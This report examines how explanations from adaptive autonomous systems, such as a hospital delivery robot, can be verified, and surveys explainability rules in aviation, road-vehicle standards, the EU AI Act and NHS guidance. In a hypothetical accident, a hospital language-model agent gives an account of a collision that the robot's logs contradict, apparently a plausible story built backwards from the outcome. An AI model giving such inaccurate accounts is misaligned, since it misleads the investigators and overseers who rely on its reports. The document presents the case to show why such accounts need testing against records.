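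The updated case also needs to keep the reason for an adaptation apart from the evidence that somebody or something verified it. A record of the speed change might contain:

- Reason: 12 of the last 20 deliveries were late.
- Change: normal speed raised from 1 to 1.4 metres per second.
- Verification: the robot slows within 1.87 metres, against a limit of 2.
- Assumptions: braking of at least 0.8, and detection at four metres.
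- Check completed: 06:02, before the change took effect.

The reason could be wrong without affecting safety. If the deliveries were late because the pharmacy was slow to pack them, the higher speed would be pointless, but the braking calculation would still be correct. A good reason also can't make up for a missing calculation. An assessor can test whether a developer has confused the two by removing the reason and seeing whether the safety argument is weaker. The reason is still worth keeping because it helps engineers predict the next adaptation and fix the delay at the pharmacy.

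Verification can take longer than the robot can wait. EASE's model checker needed 436 seconds on average for one estimate. The robot can keep its old speed while it waits for a result, but it can't stand in a crowded corridor for seven minutes before each detour. Engineers can avoid this delay by verifying a range of adaptations in advance. The braking formula shows that any normal speed up to 1.3 metres per second meets the two-metre limit on both dry and wet floors, so the robot could choose any speed in that range without a new calculation.

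### Checking whether the system is still within its limits

Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018), in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, propose that a system monitor whether it remains within the bounds under which it was certified, which they call self-certification. The system can detect that it has left those bounds, or is about to, and act to stop the problem from getting worse, but it can't approve itself for new conditions.

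The proposal relies on two models. A safety model contains the assumptions, expectations and mitigations from the safety case in a form that the software can check. A self model describes the system's components and how they should behave. In one example, a sensor provides only 10 updates per second instead of the 20 it should. The software classifies the sensor as faulty and may notify the operator, change the mission or rely on other sensors.

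The delivery robot's safety model might require braking of at least 0.6, while its self model tracks the braking in its last 100 stops. If worn brakes reduced braking from 0.8 to 0.65, the robot could call for maintenance before braking fell to the limit. A system that explained only its adaptations would miss the decline, because the robot hasn't adapted.

Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that a sensor that sends wrong data at the correct rate is often harder to detect. The robot also can't check an assumption that is missing from its safety model. Fisher and colleagues note that certification is a legal judgement that the risk is acceptable and doesn't guarantee safety. So even a correct report that the robot is within its bounds shows only that the original approval still applies.

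A warning that a limit has been crossed is easier to verify than most explanations. In *2.8 Explainability*, their guidance on autonomous vehicles, Omeiza and Kunze suggest sending a vehicle's position error continuously to its operation centre. If the error became too large, an alarm would prompt immediate action, such as parking safely. The delivery robot might report "Position error 14 centimetres, limit 10: stopping". A technician can compare the two numbers and act on them before anyone knows that the glass doors caused the error.

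### Records and explanations after an accident

In a hypothetical accident, the robot hits a trolley outside ward 8 at 1 metre per second and injures the patient lying on it. The hospital's language-model agent explains that the trolley came out of a side door too late for the robot to stop. But camera images in the robot's log show the trolley in the middle of the corridor for four seconds before the collision. For those four seconds, the log records zero people detected and a commanded speed of 1 metre per second.

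The investigators can reject the agent's explanation and conclude that the detector missed the patient, but they can't tell from the log why it did. To find out, they could run the same version of the detector on pictures of other patients lying down, or change the lighting in the recorded images and see whether it then detects the patient. A robot that adapts needs to preserve the software and settings it was using at the time, because its current version may react differently.

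Omeiza and Kunze quote advice to the UK Law Commission from the National Physical Laboratory, which recommended both that investigators should be able to question an autonomous vehicle's decision-making system after an incident and that the vehicle should store key data from before, during and after the incident. Others have proposed a "black box" like an aircraft's flight recorder.

One common way to make a log tamper-resistant is to give each entry a short code, called a hash, calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's code. If someone later changes a recorded speed from 1 metre per second to 0.3, the codes for that entry and all later ones no longer match. Somebody outside the company needs a copy of a recent code, because otherwise anyone who controls the log could recalculate all the codes. The codes protect entries from later changes but don't correct sensor errors.

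| Evidence | What investigators can infer | What they can't infer from it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Protected record of inputs and commands | What data the robot received, what it ordered and when | Whether the data were accurate, or why a neural network reacted as it did |
| Record of the rule that fired | Which rule produced the command | Whether the rule was safe |
| Replay with one input changed | Whether that input affected the command in the replay | Whether the replay reproduces everything that mattered on the day |
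| Explanation generated later | A possible cause to test | Whether that cause was at work |

In 2018, a self-driving test car in Arizona hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. Oxford researchers on SAX, a project on explanations for autonomous vehicles, refer to her death on a page hosted by the University of York. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's recorded data to establish that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, never as a pedestrian. An explanation that the car "did not detect a pedestrian" would have been true, but it could have led investigators to look for a sensor failure. The sequence of classifications pointed them to the software instead.

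The SAX team built its explanations from a tree of the vehicle's actions, its observations and the rules of the road. Different paths through the tree produced different kinds of explanation, and the team worked out by hand what each path implied about accountability, particularly in collisions. In one user study, people who were told why the car had *not* done something else consistently performed better on tasks than people given other kinds of explanation, except in near misses. This result is useful for deciding how to present findings to a court or a passenger.

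An explanation is weaker evidence about causes. One SAX program predicts a vehicle's actions from driving data and then explains the prediction. Its explanation can be faithful to the program's own reasoning and still give the wrong reason for the vehicle's action, because the vehicle's controller may have reached the same decision differently. Omeiza and Kunze note that researchers in autonomous driving have mostly evaluated explanations through user studies rather than tests of faithfulness. An investigator should therefore treat such an explanation as a lead unless someone has tested it against the vehicle's controller.

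A later explanation can also depend on information that the controller didn't have when it acted. When the agent wrote its account, it knew that the robot had hit a trolley, and it could have worked backwards from the collision to a likely story. That knowledge could not have influenced the entries that the robot logged before the impact.

Investigators and courts also need different answers. *Artificial intelligence explainability* distinguishes describing how a model reached its output from justifying that output. It argues that current methods provide the description, but a justification has to refer to decisions people made during development. The robot's log can show that its detector missed a patient on a trolley. Judging whether the developer was justified in releasing a detector trained on few examples of such patients requires the developer's training records, test reports and emails.

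### What standards and laws require

Regulators increasingly want AI systems to be explainable, but few of their documents specify how to verify that an explanation is correct. In the table, a "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system, such as the hospital.

| Rule or guidance | Status in December 2026 | Whom the explanation serves | Whether its correctness must be shown |
|---|---|---|---|
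| European aviation guidance | Guidance, with the latest issue published as a proposal | Users, organisations and authorities | Evidence should be in proportion to the risk |
| European aviation rule proposal | Proposed in November 2025 | Users, organisations and authorities | Evidence should be in proportion to the risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800, road vehicles | Voluntary | Mainly the assessor | Yes, if the safety argument relies on it |
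| IEEE 7001, autonomous systems | Voluntary | Users, the public, assessors, investigators and lawyers | Information must be honest, but honesty doesn't establish faithfulness |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | The deployer | Instructions must be correct; no separate test of each explanation |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | The person overseeing the system | No separate test |
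| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Applied from August 2026 | The affected person | It must be clear and meaningful; no separate test |
| UK AI Airlock | Findings from a pilot | Mainly the assessor | The findings create no legal duty |
| NHS framework proposal | Independent proposal from November 2025 | Safety officers and clinicians | It compares explanations with clinical expectations |

#### Aviation

The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, separates the two uses of an explanation more clearly than most. The second issue of its Concept Paper on AI, from March 2024, covers explanations for development and for analysis after operations, such as an investigator's, under AI assurance. It covers explanations for people using the system during operations, such as pilots, in the chapter on human factors.

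On 10 November 2025, EASA published a rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that a second proposal will connect this general framework to existing aviation rules. On 3 June 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of its Concept Paper, with ten weeks for comments. This issue extends the paper to reinforcement learning and to EASA's highest level of automation, at which people may have little or no opportunity to intervene in real time.

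In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if an organisation independently verifies everything it produces. If people rely on its output for a safety-related activity without such verification, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk. By the same reasoning, explanation software that only suggests possible causes for engineers to test could need little assurance, but software whose explanations go straight into a safety case would need a good deal.

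#### Road vehicles and other autonomous systems

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI safety in road vehicles, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which has a lower status than a full international standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the assurance argument for an AI system and measures to keep the system safe in operation. A developer can include an explanation in that argument but has to justify relying on it, as with any other evidence.

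Omeiza and Kunze find existing regulations on explainability too general because the regulations don't specify what particular technologies must explain to particular people. IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, is more specific about the people. It sets levels of transparency for five groups: users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. A robot can therefore achieve a high level for users and a low one for investigators. The standard's definition of transparency requires honest information relevant to the causes of a system's behaviour, which excludes deliberate deception. However, a developer can still honestly pass on a wrong explanation.

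#### The EU AI Act

Three articles of the AI Act bear directly on explanations. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret and use their output properly. The system's instructions must also describe any changes the provider had already planned when the system was first assessed, which matters for systems that adapt. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them.

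The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment dated 8 July 2026, postponed Articles 13 and 14. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software that prioritises emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

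The amendment did not change Article 86, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. A patient whom emergency software ranked too low could ask the hospital to explain the software's role and the main elements of the decision. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, this duty falls on the hospital, which is supposed to get the necessary information from the provider's Article 13 instructions. But Article 13 does not require the provider to supply those instructions until December 2027. The rules that classify such software as high-risk also apply only from that date, so it is doubtful how much patients can use the right before then.

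The delivery robot falls under another set of rules. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the amendment moved machinery out of the full high-risk regime. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The requirements of Articles 13 and 14 should therefore apply to the robot through that regulation. The ventilator model is more likely to come under the AI Act itself, because medical devices remain in the high-risk regime, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

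Some messages on the robot's screen could legally count as safety components. The European Union's amended definition of a safety component covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, as well as those whose failure would endanger people. A component that only assists users does not belong to the first group. A message telling a nurse why her delivery is late would probably not count as a safety component. A warning meant to make her stop the robot before an icy ramp probably would, because the hospital relies on it to prevent an accident.

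A company that sells a high-risk system before the relevant date can also keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For adaptive systems, it could be hard to tell when a design change is significant. A speed change within a range the provider planned and documented should be easier to defend than a new rule the robot learned by itself, and a good record of adaptations would help show which had occurred.

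Developers still have little detailed guidance on how to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, the one on quality management. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Until the other standards are ready, providers have to decide for themselves what evidence would show that their explanations are good enough.

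#### Health care

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, helps companies test medical AI products through a programme called the AI Airlock. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* draws on the programme's pilot to argue that assurance for generative AI should combine information about the whole model with a rationale for each output, so that the product's behaviour can be traced and audited throughout its life. But an auditor would need to test a rationale written by a language model before treating it as a record of how the model reached its output.

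That paper, by an independent researcher rather than the NHS, proposes five checkpoints, from identifying hazards to monitoring the system after release. For example, feature rankings go into the hazard log, and explanations of individual cases support verification. The paper illustrates the proposal with a simulated warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

This would make explanations easy for an assessor to find. However, one of the checks is whether an explanation agrees with clinical expectations, which tests plausibility. The framework also accepts outputs from methods such as SHAP and LIME. The informativeness theorem shows that, without further guarantees, these outputs may reveal very little about a complex model, so a safety officer should add a test with planted causes before using them to support a claim.

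The last checkpoint is the most relevant to a system that changes. It tracks whether explanations shift over time and triggers review or retraining if they do. Suppose the sepsis system's average SHAP value for body temperature doubles in January. The model may have changed, or winter infections may have brought in more patients with a fever. The shift is a good reason to investigate, and the hospital should start by running the model on a fixed set of old patient records. If the outputs are the same as before, the change is probably in the patients rather than the model. The hospital would then need to check the model's accuracy on its new patients, because an unchanged model can still be unsafe for them.
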